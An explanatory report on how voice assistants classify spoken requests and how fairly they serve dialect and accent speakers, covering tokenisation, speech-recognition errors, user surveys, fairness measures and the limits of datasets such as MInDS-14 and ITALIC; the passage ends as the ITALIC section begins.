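# Dialect and accent gaps in intent classification for voice assistants

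## How a voice assistant identifies a request, and what dialect changes

A voice assistant is software that acts on short spoken requests, such as to set an alarm or play a song. Before it can act, it has to identify the kind of request. Engineers usually draw up a fixed list of purposes, or intents, and train a system to assign each request to one of them, which is called intent classification. For example, questions about the weather, such as "Is it cold today?", are labelled "weather/find" in the list that Blaschke, Winkler and Plank (2026) use for German requests in *Standard-to-Dialect Transfer Trends Differ across Text and Speech*.

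One intent covers many wordings. For *Speech Model Pre-training for End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding*, Lugosch, Ravanelli and colleagues (2019) built a set of English home commands with 248 phrases for 31 intents. "Turn on the lights", "switch the lights on" and "lights on" all express the same intent.

An assistant can rarely act on the intent alone. *SLURP* (Bastianelli, Vanzo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who asks to add brunch with Aaronson on Saturday morning to the calendar. The intent is to create a calendar entry, but the assistant also needs the event, the day, the time of day and the person. Extracting both intents and such details from speech is called spoken language understanding (SLU).

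### Three ways to get from a request to a label

A text-only system takes a written request, such as "Is it cold today?", and returns its intent, in this case "weather/find". Researchers often use these systems because written requests are easier to collect than recordings, and because the same classifier can serve as the second half of a real voice assistant.

The conventional design is a cascaded system. A microphone records the question, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns the recording into written words, and a text classifier uses the transcript to pick the label. The classifier has no access to the recording, so if the recogniser writes the wrong word, the classifier receives only that word.

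In a speech-only system, one model maps the recording directly to an intent such as "weather/find", without first producing a transcript. Lugosch and colleagues point out that such a model can also use information that a transcript leaves out, such as intonation.

### How a classifier picks one label

All three systems use an encoder, a neural network that turns its input into vectors (lists of numbers) representing the meaning of each part in context. Training an encoder from scratch takes a lot of data, and labelled requests are scarce, so developers start with a pretrained encoder, which has already been trained extensively on other material.

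For text, that training is a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure for BERT, a widely used encoder. The training program picks 15% of the words and word parts in a text, blanks out most of them, and has the model predict the originals from the words on both sides. After each wrong prediction, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal weights. Nobody has to label the text, so it can run to billions of words. To predict well in a sentence like "it is ___ today, take a coat", the model needs weights that capture which words tend to appear with coats and weather, and these patterns make the encoder useful later.

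Fine-tuning adapts the encoder to a particular task. Developers add a small classification layer on top and train it on requests that people have labelled with the right intent, often adjusting the encoder's weights slightly as well. In BERT, a special marker at the start of the input yields a vector of 768 numbers that represents the whole request. The classification layer multiplies this vector by a table of weights with one column per intent, which gives one score for each intent. With ten intents, the table holds 7,680 weights.

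A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In an invented example with three intents, "Is it cold today?" scores 2 for "weather/find", 1 for "alarm/set_alarm" and 0 for "PlayMusic". The probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the system answers with the weather. The probabilities always add up to 100%, and the system picks an intent even for nonsense, unless the developers have added a "none of these" label or a rule for rejecting doubtful cases.

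The same method can be used for topic classification, where the labels are subjects, such as sport or politics, and the inputs are ordinary sentences. The encoder stays the same, but the classification layer has one column per topic and is trained on a different set of labelled examples. Blaschke and colleagues call the two tasks conceptually similar and use topics for Swiss German because they had no suitable recordings with intent labels. Topic classification is a reasonable but imperfect substitute, since a single word like "alarm" often identifies a request, while a sentence about politics may not contain any such word.

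### Standard variety, dialect and accent

A dialect is a regional or social variety of a language that differs from the standard variety in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. The standard variety is the form that grammars and dictionaries codify and schools teach. For example, "Is it cold today?" is "Ist es heute kalt?" in Standard German and "Is es heid koid?" in Bavarian, a group of dialects in the south of the German-speaking area.

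This sentence shows only the first of those differences. The four words match one for one and come in the same order, but they sound different, so a Bavarian writes them differently. Other sentences also differ in grammar or vocabulary. For "Remind me to call Stephanie on Tuesday", the Bavarian version in Blaschke and colleagues' data puts an article before the name ("d Stephanie", literally "the Stephanie"), while the Standard German version has none. Where the Standard German sentence has "nutzen" for "use", a speaker from Lucerne in Switzerland has a different verb, "bruched".

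An accent is a difference in pronunciation alone. Someone from Munich may say "Ist es heute kalt?" with southern vowels and intonation while using standard words and grammar. It can be hard to tell from one short question whether a speaker has an accent or is speaking dialect, since the dialect form "koid" for "kalt" is also a matter of pronunciation. The distinction is easier to see in writing, because a person with only an accent writes "kalt" like everybody else. A test on written requests can therefore provide evidence about dialect but not about accent.

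Many dialects have no widely adopted spelling. Muñoz-Ortiz, Blaschke and Plank (2024) note in *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages* that this is true of Bavarian and of Alemannic, the group that includes Swiss German. People mainly speak such dialects, and when they write them, typically in informal messages, they spell by ear. "Today" is "heute" in Standard German, "heid" in the Bavarian question, "hüt" in a sentence from Bern and "höt" in the same sentence from Lucerne. Spelling can vary even within one person's writing. The translator who produced the Bavarian requests for Blaschke and colleagues' test set wrote "all" as "olle" in one request and "alle" in another.

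The differences reach the three systems at different points:

| Kind of difference | Text-only system | Cascaded system | Speech-only system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sounds | Only indirectly, if the writer spells by ear | In the recording; the recogniser may smooth them out or write wrong words | In the recording, straight into the encoder |
| Spellings | In the request as typed | Only in what the recogniser chooses to write | Nowhere |
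| Words and grammar | In the request as typed | In the recording, and in the transcript unless the recogniser swaps in standard forms | In the recording |

An accent involves only the first row.

### What an unfamiliar spelling does to a text model

A text encoder reads text as subword pieces, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces, using a stock of pieces built by counting which ones often appear side by side. In an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) show the most common method on the toy text "set new new renew reset renew". Every letter starts as a separate piece. The letters "n" and "e" appear side by side four times, more often than almost any other pair, so the program merges them into "ne". It then merges "ne" and "w" into "new". After tens of thousands of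 such merges on a large body of text, most common words have become single pieces, while rare words remain in fragments.

The tokeniser then applies these merges, in the same order, to any new text, regardless of the frequencies in that text. However often a Bavarian types "koid", a tokeniser built from standard text will split it the same way.

Srivastava and Chiang (2024), in *We're Calling an Intervention*, give a simple English example. The tokenizer keeps "coffee" whole but splits the misspelling "cofee" into "co", "fe" and "e". The encoder has a well-trained vector for "coffee", but its vectors for the three fragments aren't specific to that meaning because the fragments appear in many unrelated words. The model would have to learn that this sequence means the same as "coffee", and then do the same for each other spelling. The misspelling also affects the vectors for the surrounding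 text, because each piece's vector depends on its neighbours.

Splitting a word can be harmless. The tokeniser that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues use for illustration sensibly cuts Standard German "Herzlich willkommen" ("welcome") into "Herz", the German word for "heart", "lich", a common adjective ending, and "willkommen". It cuts the Bernese "Härzlech wiukomme" into "Hä", "rz", "le", "ch", "w", "iu" and "komme". The first six pieces are meaningless fragments, and the seventh is a German word meaning "come". Blaschke, Schütze and Plank (2023) show a similar contrast between a Standard German sentence and its Alsatian counterpart in *Does Manipulating Tokenization Aid Cross-Lingual Transfer?*, where "alemannische" ("Alemannic") is split into three pieces and "alemànnischi" into six.

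The spelling is unfamiliar because labelled dialect requests for training hardly exist. Researchers usually fine-tune on the standard variety and test on the dialect, which is called standard-to-dialect transfer. The pretraining text and the text used to build the tokeniser are also mostly in the standard variety.

Poor subword splitting is only one contributor to the disadvantage of dialect text, which *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) traces to several stages of a language model's training and use. The tokeniser can keep a dialect word whole and the word can still be useless to the classifier, because the encoder associates the string with another meaning or had very few examples of it in training. Some dialect spellings also split rather well. In one of Yang's examples, "buildin'" becomes "build", "in" and an apostrophe, which keeps the informative part.

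### When a misheard word changes the intent

In a cascaded system, the Bavarian speaker's spelling habits no longer matter because the recogniser produces the text. Most recognisers have no setting for Bavarian, so the user or developer sets the language to German, and the recogniser outputs the closest German match. If the output is "Ist es heute kalt?", the classifier receives standard German with no trace of the dialect. Converting dialect to standard written language is called normalisation, and here it happens as a side effect of speech recognition.

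The cascaded route can also go wrong, as in Blaschke and colleagues' example transcript, "Ist es halt keut?" "Halt" is a German filler word meaning roughly "just", and "keut" is not a word. The transcript has lost both "today" and "cold", so nothing in it indicates that the request is about the weather.

The type of recogniser affects the kind of mistake. OpenAI's Whisper models include a component that works like a language model and favours likely sequences of words, so their errors often look like German. Other recognisers convert sound to characters one after another, without using information about which words are plausible. Their output tends to be closer to what the speaker said, but in spellings that don't appear in any classifier's training data.

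Whether a transcription mistake matters depends mostly on which word it changes. When the speaker in Blaschke and colleagues' recordings asks in Bavarian to see all reminders ("Zoag ma olle Erinnerungen"), the large Whisper model writes "Zeug mir alle Erinnerungen", which means "beget me all reminders". The sentence is absurd but still fairly good input for a classifier, because it keeps the word "Erinnerungen" ("reminders"), and "me all" suggests showing reminders rather than setting one. The request to show all alarms, "Zoag alle Wegga", becomes "Zwerg-Olewecke". "Zwerg" means "dwarf", "Olewecke" is not a word, and nothing in the transcript matches "Wecker", the German word for alarms.

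The same dialect, speaker and recogniser produced both transcripts. A plausible reason they differ is that Bavarian keeps "Erinnerungen" close to its standard German form but changes "Wecker". A keyword can also survive in a form that is hard to use. In another request, a different recogniser joined the four words "Stei ma a Erinnerung" into "steimeerinnerung", and the tokeniser may not separate "erinnerung" ("reminder") from the rest.

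Some recognition errors leave the intent intact but get a detail wrong. In the calendar example from Bastianelli and colleagues, the recogniser turns "Aaronson" into "Aron's son", so the assistant correctly creates an entry but invites the wrong person. Other errors, even very small ones, can reverse a request. If the recogniser writes "on" for "off" in "turn off the lights", the sentence is still fluent but has the opposite intent.

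### A classifier that works from sound

A speech-only system avoids both the tokeniser and the transcript. Its encoder is also pretrained, but on recordings. Lugosch and colleagues first trained theirs to predict the individual speech sounds and words in recorded English. They then kept the lower layers and replaced the parts that made those predictions with a new one trained to predict intents. Many later systems add a classification layer to the encoder of a trained speech recogniser, much as one would with a text encoder.

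Classifying intent directly from audio could help with dialect because sound is continuous. A vowel somewhere between two others produces a signal somewhere between theirs, and an encoder can in principle treat it as a near match. Text split into subword pieces lacks this continuity, so a word with one changed letter may have no pieces in common with the original.

Relying on similar sounds can also cause errors, however. Lugosch and colleagues report that if their model's training commands mention only a "bedroom" and a "washroom", it takes "bathroom" to mean the bedroom, because those two words sound more alike, although "washroom" has the right meaning. A text encoder would have a better chance because "bathroom" and "washroom" appear in similar sentences in its pretraining data. A speech model may therefore cope with "koid", which at least begins like "kalt" and sits in the same place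 in the question. But the Lucerne speaker's "bruched" sounds nothing like "nutzen", and a model cannot connect the two unless its training material contained "bruched".

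## Deciding what equal service means and how to measure it

Testing whether an assistant serves dialect speakers as well as everyone else requires deciding what to measure. Accuracy is the usual choice, but two systems with the same accuracy can cause their users very different amounts of trouble, so it helps to know what happens when an assistant gets a request wrong.

### What a misunderstood request costs

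In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson, all of whom described themselves as speakers of underrepresented American dialects. When the technology fails to recognise their speech, 83% repeat themselves. The questionnaire offered more detailed options outside Atlanta, and among those respondents 73% speak louder, 71% slow down, 60% change their words and 69% end up doing the task by hand. In the full sample, 51% said that assistants had taken their words out of context or done things they hadn't intended.

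Half of the respondents also ticked "stop using technology", including 20 of the 25 people in Tucson. Since everyone in the sample was a regular user, many who ticked it presumably meant that they give up on a particular device or task, not on voice technology altogether. Everybody has to repeat a request now and then, and the survey had no comparison group of standard-dialect speakers, so we can't tell from the 83% how much of the repetition is due to dialect.

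An earlier study has the same limitation and a more selective sample. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, had 30 African American users keep a diary about using voice technology for two weeks. They chose people who had reported errors and who believed that their way of speaking caused them. Twenty-eight said they change how they talk to get better results, and 23 felt frustrated when errors occurred. Because everyone in the sample already had the problem, these figures are weak evidence of how common it is. The diaries are more useful for showing what goes wrong. One participant's phone called the wrong person without asking for confirmation, and some users went back to setting timers by hand.

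For *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (2024), Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues interviewed 19 speakers of African American Language, a variety of English that many African Americans speak. They describe the extra work these speakers do to be understood as invisible labour, which includes correcting transcripts, typing instead of speaking, and switching to a more standard way of talking before the device has made any mistake. One owner of a Google Home speaker leaves the talking to family members because "it never understands".

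A company that looks only at its usage logs could miss nearly all of this. The log contains a success if a user switches to standard English and the assistant then gets the request right, or if the user's daughter makes the request instead. It contains nothing if the user gives up.

Some of the harm is emotional. Several of Liang and Wassink's interviewees believed the designers had not considered people like them, but still blamed themselves when a device failed. One person in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." In the diary study, five of the 30 participants attributed errors to the way they had spoken, although more blamed the technology.

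In all these cases the user at least knows that something has gone wrong. In *Mind the Accent Gap*, Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026) found errors that a customer might never notice. At the British bank NatWest, they recorded 90 people asking questions about spending and budgets, such as how much they had spent at a certain shop. A speech recogniser transcribed each question, and a large language model turned the transcript into a query on the customer's account. Recognisers sometimes wrote "sixteen" or "six" for "60", so a question about the last 60 days of spending produced a total for 16 or 6 days, with no sign of a problem.

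In another recording, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" became "Hi Monte Santesco last year", and the system gave no answer. That is annoying, but a customer would know to ask again. Haq and colleagues don't break down the confusion over "60" by accent, so the example illustrates what a recognition error can do but doesn't show that accents cause this one.

Public services could produce similar failures. In *Versteasch du mi?*, Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi (2026) warn that automated systems may misunderstand or ignore citizens who write in dialect. They suggest that under the European Union's AI Act, such a failure in public administration might violate the right to non-discrimination. They do not estimate how often such failures happen.

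### What dialect speakers want

Some dialect speakers do not want to speak dialect to a machine. The best evidence on this for German is an online survey from autumn 2023, reported in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked 327 speakers of German dialects and of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, how useful they would find various technologies for their own variety. Assistants that understand dialect were the clear favourite, with 71% in favour and 20% against, and support rose to 87% among the 46 Swiss respondents. Dialect has high prestige in Switzerland, and people there often reserve Standard German for writing.

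Respondents were less interested in machines that produce dialect. Only 48% thought it would be useful for an assistant to answer in dialect, and some worried that it would get their dialect wrong. Most (59%) opposed spellcheckers for dialect. Several explained that they want their spelling to reflect exactly how people talk where they live, and that a spellchecker would push them towards an arbitrary standard.

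These percentages probably overstate demand. The survey spread through social media, mailing lists and dialect societies, and about a third of the respondents were active in preserving their dialect. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the technologies, but other people with strong feelings about dialect may have been more likely to take part too. The questionnaire also asked whether a tool would be useful, not whether the respondent would use it, so some respondents may have been thinking of other people's needs.

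The position of the 20% who were against is understandable, since most speakers of German dialects also speak Standard German. Blaschke and colleagues cite a survey of 37 creole speakers in which those highly proficient in the local prestige language were less interested in technology for their creole. According to Platzgummer and colleagues, people in South Tyrol, a largely German-speaking province in northern Italy, speak Standard German mostly at school and with German-speaking tourists. Some of them may also see talking to an assistant as an occasion for Standard German.

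A low score on dialect requests therefore doesn't affect dialect speakers who would never make those requests in dialect. It matters more to people who find switching to the standard variety tiring or can't do it well. This reasoning doesn't apply to accents, because someone who speaks Standard German with a strong regional accent has already switched, and few people can drop an accent at will.

### Comparing two systems

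Suppose a developer has to choose between two intent classifiers. In this invented example, system A identifies 95% of requests correctly in the standard variety and 90% in the dialect. System B manages 60% and 54%. Four common measures give these results:

| Measure | System A | System B | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect gap | 5 points | 6 points | Finding how many more requests per hundred fail in dialect |
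| Ratio of error rates (dialect ÷ standard) | 2.0 | 1.15 | Finding how many times as often dialect speakers meet a failure |
| Accuracy of the worst-served group | 90% | 54% | Finding out whether the system is usable for everyone |
| Subgroup divergence of the dialect, if one request in five is in dialect | −4 points | −4.8 points | Finding which of many groups do worse than the average user |

System A has a slightly smaller dialect gap than system B, but B has a much lower ratio of dialect to standard error rates. Both comparisons are correct. For 20 requests a day to A, a speaker of the standard variety will have about one failure and a dialect speaker will have two. With B, the figures are eight and about nine. Dialect speakers are worse off with both systems, but A's dialect users have twice as many failures as its standard users, while B fails often for both groups.

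B's lower ratio is not a good reason to choose it, because B fails dialect speakers more than four times as often as A does and also serves standard speakers far worse. Four in five of Liang and Wassink's respondents expected speech recognition to understand them at least 75% of the time, and B would not meet that expectation in either variety. The ratio is still useful for comparing systems with similar overall accuracy, especially very good systems, where the gap in points has to be small. If accuracy is 99% for standard speakers and 97% for dialect speakers, the gap is only two points, but dialect speakers meet three times as many failures.

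The comparison also depends on whether the developer divides accuracies or error rates. With accuracies, A's score on dialect is 95% of its score on standard speech and B's is 90%, so A now looks better. A claim that a system is "10% worse" for dialect speakers could mean that its accuracy is 10 percentage points lower, that its accuracy is lower by a tenth, or that it makes 10% more errors.

Real systems can look much like A and B. *τ-Voice* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, tests how accents affect success on retail tasks. Google's agent completed 45% of the tasks without accents and 44% with them, while OpenAI's completed 71% and 60%. Google's agent had almost no gap, but a caller with an accent would still have done better with OpenAI's. The accented voices were synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ for real callers.

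### Choosing the groups and the reference

With more than two groups, the tester also has to decide which groups to compare. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, show how much this choice can matter. They trained a Dutch recogniser on adult native speakers and tested it on five other groups: children, teenagers, older adults, and non-native teenagers and adults. They then trained it again with altered copies of the recordings, some faster or slower. On speech addressed to a machine, the average word error rate (WER) over the five groups fell from 49.2% to 41.4%, and every group benefited.

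Whether retraining made the system fairer depends on the reference group and on whether one subtracts or divides error rates. The native teenagers, who already had the lowest error rate, improved the most, so the other groups' average error-rate gap with them grew from 13.2 to 18.7 points. Patel and colleagues also compared all five groups with adult native speakers in telephone conversations. The average gap with those adults shrank from 25.5 to 21.5 points but stayed the same as a proportion of the adults' error rate. These groups differ in age and native language, not in dialect, but the same calculations would apply to dialect groups. For a dialect test, the standard variety is the natural reference, and the tester should fix it before seeing the results.

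Subgroup divergence is the difference between a model's performance on a subgroup and its performance on the whole dataset, so it doesn't require a reference group. It suits data with many overlapping groups, such as older women from one region or men who recorded in a noisy room, where no single group is the obvious standard. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis (2021) introduced the measure in *Identifying Biased Subgroups in Ranking and Classification*, where they also calculate how much each attribute, such as age or region, contributes to a subgroup's divergence.

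A drawback of divergence is that it depends on each group's share of the data. In the table, one request in five is in dialect, so system A's overall accuracy is 94% and its accuracy on dialect requests is 4 points lower. If half the requests were in dialect, overall accuracy would be 92.5% and the divergence would fall to 2.5 points, even though accuracy for each group would be unchanged. Divergence figures from two datasets are therefore hard to compare unless the groups have similar shares in both.

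The accuracy of the worst-served group depends on how finely the tester divides the speakers. Haq and colleagues put people from Northern Ireland, Manchester, Yorkshire, Wales and the Midlands into one group, "Other British". Under most conditions this group had the lowest scores with every recogniser. The group's average can't show whether Welsh speakers fared worse than Yorkshire speakers, but splitting its roughly 20 members five ways would have left only about four in each group.

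Small groups also make the lowest score unreliable. Suppose ten dialect groups supply 50 requests each and a system's true accuracy is 90% for all of them. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be around 83% by chance alone, so a tester who reports only the worst group would suggest a gap between dialects that doesn't exist.

A gap can also appear because the groups ask for different things. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of weather questions and 80% of reminders right for both standard and dialect speakers. If standard speakers ask for both equally often, their overall accuracy is 89%. If four out of five requests from dialect speakers are reminders, theirs is 83.6%. The gap is 5.4 points even though dialect makes no difference to accuracy on either intent. Comparing accuracy intent by intent removes this effect, and so does giving both groups the same requests, which is one reason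 parallel data are valuable.

The comparison by intent is a version of a criterion called equal opportunity. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, distinguishes equal opportunity from demographic parity, which requires a system to give each outcome equally often to every group. Demographic parity makes little sense for intents, because if Bavarians set more reminders than other people, a good assistant should assign that label to their requests more often.

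Lin and colleagues also list several measures that summarise many groups in one number, such as the largest gap between any two groups or the standard deviation of their scores. With two groups these add nothing, since the largest gap is the dialect gap and the standard deviation is half of it. With ten or twenty dialects they are convenient, but they don't show which dialect does badly, so each dialect's score should appear next to them.

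### Why the right intent may not be enough

The measures so far work with any definition of a correct answer, but the choice of definition can greatly change the result. Intent accuracy counts a request as correct if the intent label is right. Exact match also requires every detail to be right. If a user asks for an alarm at seven and gets one at eleven, only exact match counts that as an error.

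Exact match tends to enlarge small differences. Suppose a request has five parts and a system gets each part right 95% of the time in the standard variety and 93% of the time in dialect. If the errors are independent, it gets all five right in 77.4% of standard requests (0.95 to the fifth power) and 69.6% of dialect requests, so a two-point gap on each part becomes a gap of almost eight points on the whole request.

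Haq and colleagues count a bank query as correct only if all five of its parts match exactly, including what to compute, the time period and which transactions to use. With clear recordings, 22% of the queries were wrong. The time period was wrong in a third of these failures. The choice of what to compute, the closest equivalent to an intent, was wrong in less than 1%, so testing that choice alone would have missed most of the failures.

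WER measures only the transcript, which is produced before the intent is classified. It treats all words as equally important, but some matter more to the intent than others. For the request "could you please turn off the kitchen lights", a recogniser that writes "on" for "off" gets one word in eight wrong, a WER of 12.5%, but reverses the intent. One that writes "good you peas turn off a kitchen lights" has a WER of 37.5%, but a classifier will probably still find the right intent.

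Even so, WER is often a good guide when choosing between recognisers. Haq and colleagues compared 11 recogniser configurations and found a correlation of −0.93 between WER and exact match, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The correlation was between −0.87 and −0.98 for three of their four accent groups, but only −0.29 for Scottish speakers. The main reason was a version of Qwen3-ASR that processed audio in one-second chunks. Its WER was 22% for Scottish speakers and about 13% for everyone else, but its exact match evidently didn't fall in proportion.

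The same recogniser produced the highest WER in the study, 49.8%, when other people were talking in the background. Exact match was still 67%, because most of the errors were extra filler words. The recogniser preserved "groceries", for example, more often than another recogniser with a lower WER.

The group with the lower WER can still get worse service. With one recogniser that the bank had adapted to its own data, WER was 15.2% for Scottish speakers and 15.8% for speakers from southern England, but the southern speakers had slightly higher exact match. A tester who had only the transcripts would have concluded that Scottish customers got better service.

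Dialect complicates WER in a way that accent doesn't, because someone has to decide how to spell the reference transcript. If the reference for the Bavarian question about the weather is "Ist es heute kalt?", a recogniser that writes the dialect as spoken, "Is es heid koid?", gets three of the four words wrong, for a WER of 75%. Against a Bavarian reference, the same transcript has a WER of 0%, and the standard version has 75%. The Standard German reference makes more sense for a cascaded system, because the classifier was trained on standard text. Spelling doesn't affect how exact match and intent accuracy are scored, since the correct label is the same however the request is spelled.

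Researchers nevertheless often report only WER. Of the papers that *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) covers, 180 used WER alone and 84 used more than one measure.

### Whether equal accuracy is enough

Every measure above assumes that a fair system performs equally well for everyone. Lin and colleagues call this view fairness as robustness and describe it as the earliest of three in speech research. Anyone with suitable recordings can test whether a system meets this standard, and it gives engineers a definite target. Lin and colleagues also warn that a narrow gap doesn't make a system fair if it serves every group badly, which applies to system B.

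Their main objection is that this view treats the differences between speakers as noise for engineers to remove. Their alternative, which they call fairness as representation, is about which ways of speaking a system treats as normal and who has to adapt. Judged by accuracy alone, an assistant would be fair if it correctly handled 95% of requests from both standard and dialect speakers, even if it did so only because the dialect speakers had learned to avoid their dialect. One Gulf Coast resident told Liang and Wassink, "I put on my white voice when I use it."

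Better testing can answer part of this objection. If testers record people speaking as they do at home, the accuracy figure will include the failures that users normally avoid by adapting. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring the effort directly, by counting how often people correct a system, type instead of speaking, or switch to a more standard variety. A company could probably get the first two counts from its logs. The third is harder to get, because it requires a sample of how each person normally talks. The company would also need all three counts for standard speakers, since they correct their devices too.

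Other parts of the objection have nothing to do with accuracy. A cascaded system may turn every Bavarian request into Standard German and get every intent right without ever producing a Bavarian word. This hardly matters for switching on a lamp, because the user may never see the transcript, but it matters more for dictation or when the assistant speaks. Participants in *It's not a representation of me* (2025), a study of synthetic voices, wanted to hear accents like their own, and some said they had never heard an AI voice with one. Respondents to the German survey were less enthusiastic about dialect output. Developers therefore have to ask each community whether it wants an assistant to imitate its speech.

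The third view, fairness as governance, concerns who makes these decisions. On the equal-performance view, the natural remedy for a dialect gap is to collect more dialect recordings. Lin and colleagues point out that doing so without the speakers' consent, or without benefiting them, can itself be unfair. Consent may not be hard to get, though. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 75% of respondents said they were willing to provide voice samples to improve recognition, and another 18% said they might be.

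Governance also covers which groups a test includes. Platzgummer and colleagues note that the international standard for language codes, which many data collections use, has no code for South Tyrolean. The roughly 300,000 South Tyrolean speakers come under "Bavarian", along with speakers from much of Austria and Bavaria. A good score for Bavarian may not apply to South Tyrolean speakers.

The same paper proposes that governments require companies to report a dialect gap, defined as the loss of performance compared with English. This measure would combine the gap between a dialect and its standard language with the gap between that standard language and English. If an assistant scores 95% in English, 92% in Standard German and 80% in Bavarian, the reported gap would be 15 points, although Bavarian is only 12 points behind Standard German. The rule would also have to specify which dialects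 to test. Otherwise, a company could publish one figure for Bavarian without testing anyone from South Tyrol.

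## What existing datasets can show: MInDS-14, ITALIC and others

To measure a dialect gap, a tester needs requests from people speaking dialect, but public datasets for intent classification contain very few. Two that look promising are MInDS-14, which has banking requests in three kinds of English, and ITALIC, which has recordings by people from 13 regions of Italy.

### Three kinds of English in MInDS-14

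Gerz, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Intent Detection from Spoken Data*, selected 14 of the more than 90 intents in a commercial banking assistant. They chose intents that don't overlap and that a layperson can easily understand, such as freezing a card or paying a bill. They collected 8,168 recordings in 14 language varieties. They report about 50 recordings per intent in each variety, but the averages range from 35 for Spanish to 50 for Italian.

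The speakers came from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks, and had to be native speakers from the relevant region. Each read a description of an intent and three examples, then made up a request in their own words, which is a strength of the dataset.

MInDS-14 covers 14 language varieties, but English is the only language with more than one. Its three varieties are British, American and Australian English, all national standards. Kantharuban, Vulić and Korhonen (2023), in *Quantifying the Dialect Gap and its Correlates Across Languages*, name the same three as typical of the "wealthy, standard dialects" that language technology supports while disregarding African American English. MInDS-14 also has no labels for regions within a country, so British speakers from Glasgow and Kent would have the same label.

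Gerz and colleagues tested cascaded systems. Google's speech recogniser, set to the right national variety, transcribed each recording, and a pretrained encoder, either LaBSE or mUSE, turned the transcript into a vector. A small classifier then identified the intent from the vector. In most setups, they trained the classifier on 60% of the recordings and tested it on the other 40%. They also had 660 requests from a real banking assistant, written out in English. Some setups added these to the training data, and others trained on them alone. In another group of setups, they translated all non-English transcripts into English before encoding them.

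These are the accuracies for English, in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Training data | Encoder | British | American | Australian | Best to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target variety and auxiliary | LaBSE | 96.5 | 95.1 | 93.7 | GB, US, AU |
| Target variety and auxiliary | mUSE | 94.1 | 94.6 | 96.1 | AU, US, GB |
| All 14 varieties and auxiliary | LaBSE | 94.4 | 95.3 | 94.5 | US, AU, GB |
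| Translation setup, with auxiliary | LaBSE | 94.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 | US, GB, AU |
| Translation setup, with auxiliary | mUSE | 91.6 | 97.1 | 93.4 | US, AU, GB |
| Translation setup, no auxiliary | LaBSE | 96.4 | 95.1 | 95.9 | GB, AU, US |
| Auxiliary only | LaBSE | 75.3 | 80.1 | 74.8 | US, GB, AU |
| Auxiliary only, translation setup | LaBSE | 73.6 | 76.7 | 77.1 | AU, US, GB |
| Auxiliary only | mUSE | 55.8 | 57.8 | 61.2 | AU, US, GB |

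Five of the six possible rankings of the three English varieties appear somewhere in the table. When trained on the target variety, LaBSE does best on British English and worst on Australian English, while mUSE produces the reverse order. If speakers of one variety were at a real disadvantage, that variety should instead come last in most rows.

Two rows of the table also seem to repeat the same experiment by accident. Both are for LaBSE with auxiliary data only, and they should describe the same test for English because English requests don't need translating. But American accuracy is 80.1% in one row and 76.7% in the other, and a different variety of English scores highest in each. If the setups really are identical for English, chance alone can change a score by more than three points.

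### How big a gap MInDS-14 could reveal

Much of this instability comes from the small size of the test sets. MInDS-14 has 592 British, 563 American and 654 Australian recordings, so a 40% test set contains about 237, 225 and 262 of them. In the first row of the table, the difference between British and Australian English is 2.8 points, or about 8 errors in 237 British requests against about 17 in 262 Australian ones.

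The standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* requests is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For British English it is √(0.965 × 0.035/237), or 1.2 points, and for Australian English it is 1.5 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 3.8 points. On a single run, then, the true difference could be from 1 point in favour of Australian English to 6.6 points in favour of British English.

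Averaging three runs helps less than using three separate test sets would, because the random test sets overlap. If the same requests fail each time, the margin shrinks to about 2.9 points, which is still slightly more than the observed difference. The observed difference is also the largest of the three in its row, so it is more likely than the other two to be inflated by chance.

Even this margin is probably too small, because the formula treats every request as independent and one person may have contributed several. Gerz and colleagues don't give the number of speakers, so readers can't correct for this from the paper. They warn that results vary between runs, by 3.8 points on average in this setup, so they discuss only broad trends.

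With accuracy around 95%, a test on a dataset of this size would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a five-point gap, but it would miss a two-point gap about four times in five. Detecting a two-point gap reliably would take about 2,200 test requests per variety, nearly four times as many as MInDS-14 has in total for British English.

The three groups also differ in more than accent, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. Google's recogniser has a separate version for each variety, and one version may be better than another. Some of the Australian speakers phoned an automated assistant, while the British and American ones used recording software online. Speakers also chose their own words, so an American may ask about a "checking account" and a British speaker about a "current account". If Australians had clearly done worse, any of these differences could have been the reason.

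MInDS-14 therefore rules out a very large disadvantage for any of the three national standards of English with these systems, but it provides no evidence about regional dialects.

### Regional voices reading Standard Italian

*ITALIC* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2023) is twice as large as MInDS-14 and covers only Italian. Seventy volunteers used their own devices to record 16,521 requests, covering 60 intents, on a website. They could also give their age, gender, education and region of origin. All but one described themselves as native speakers, and the native speakers came from 13 of Italy's 20 regions.

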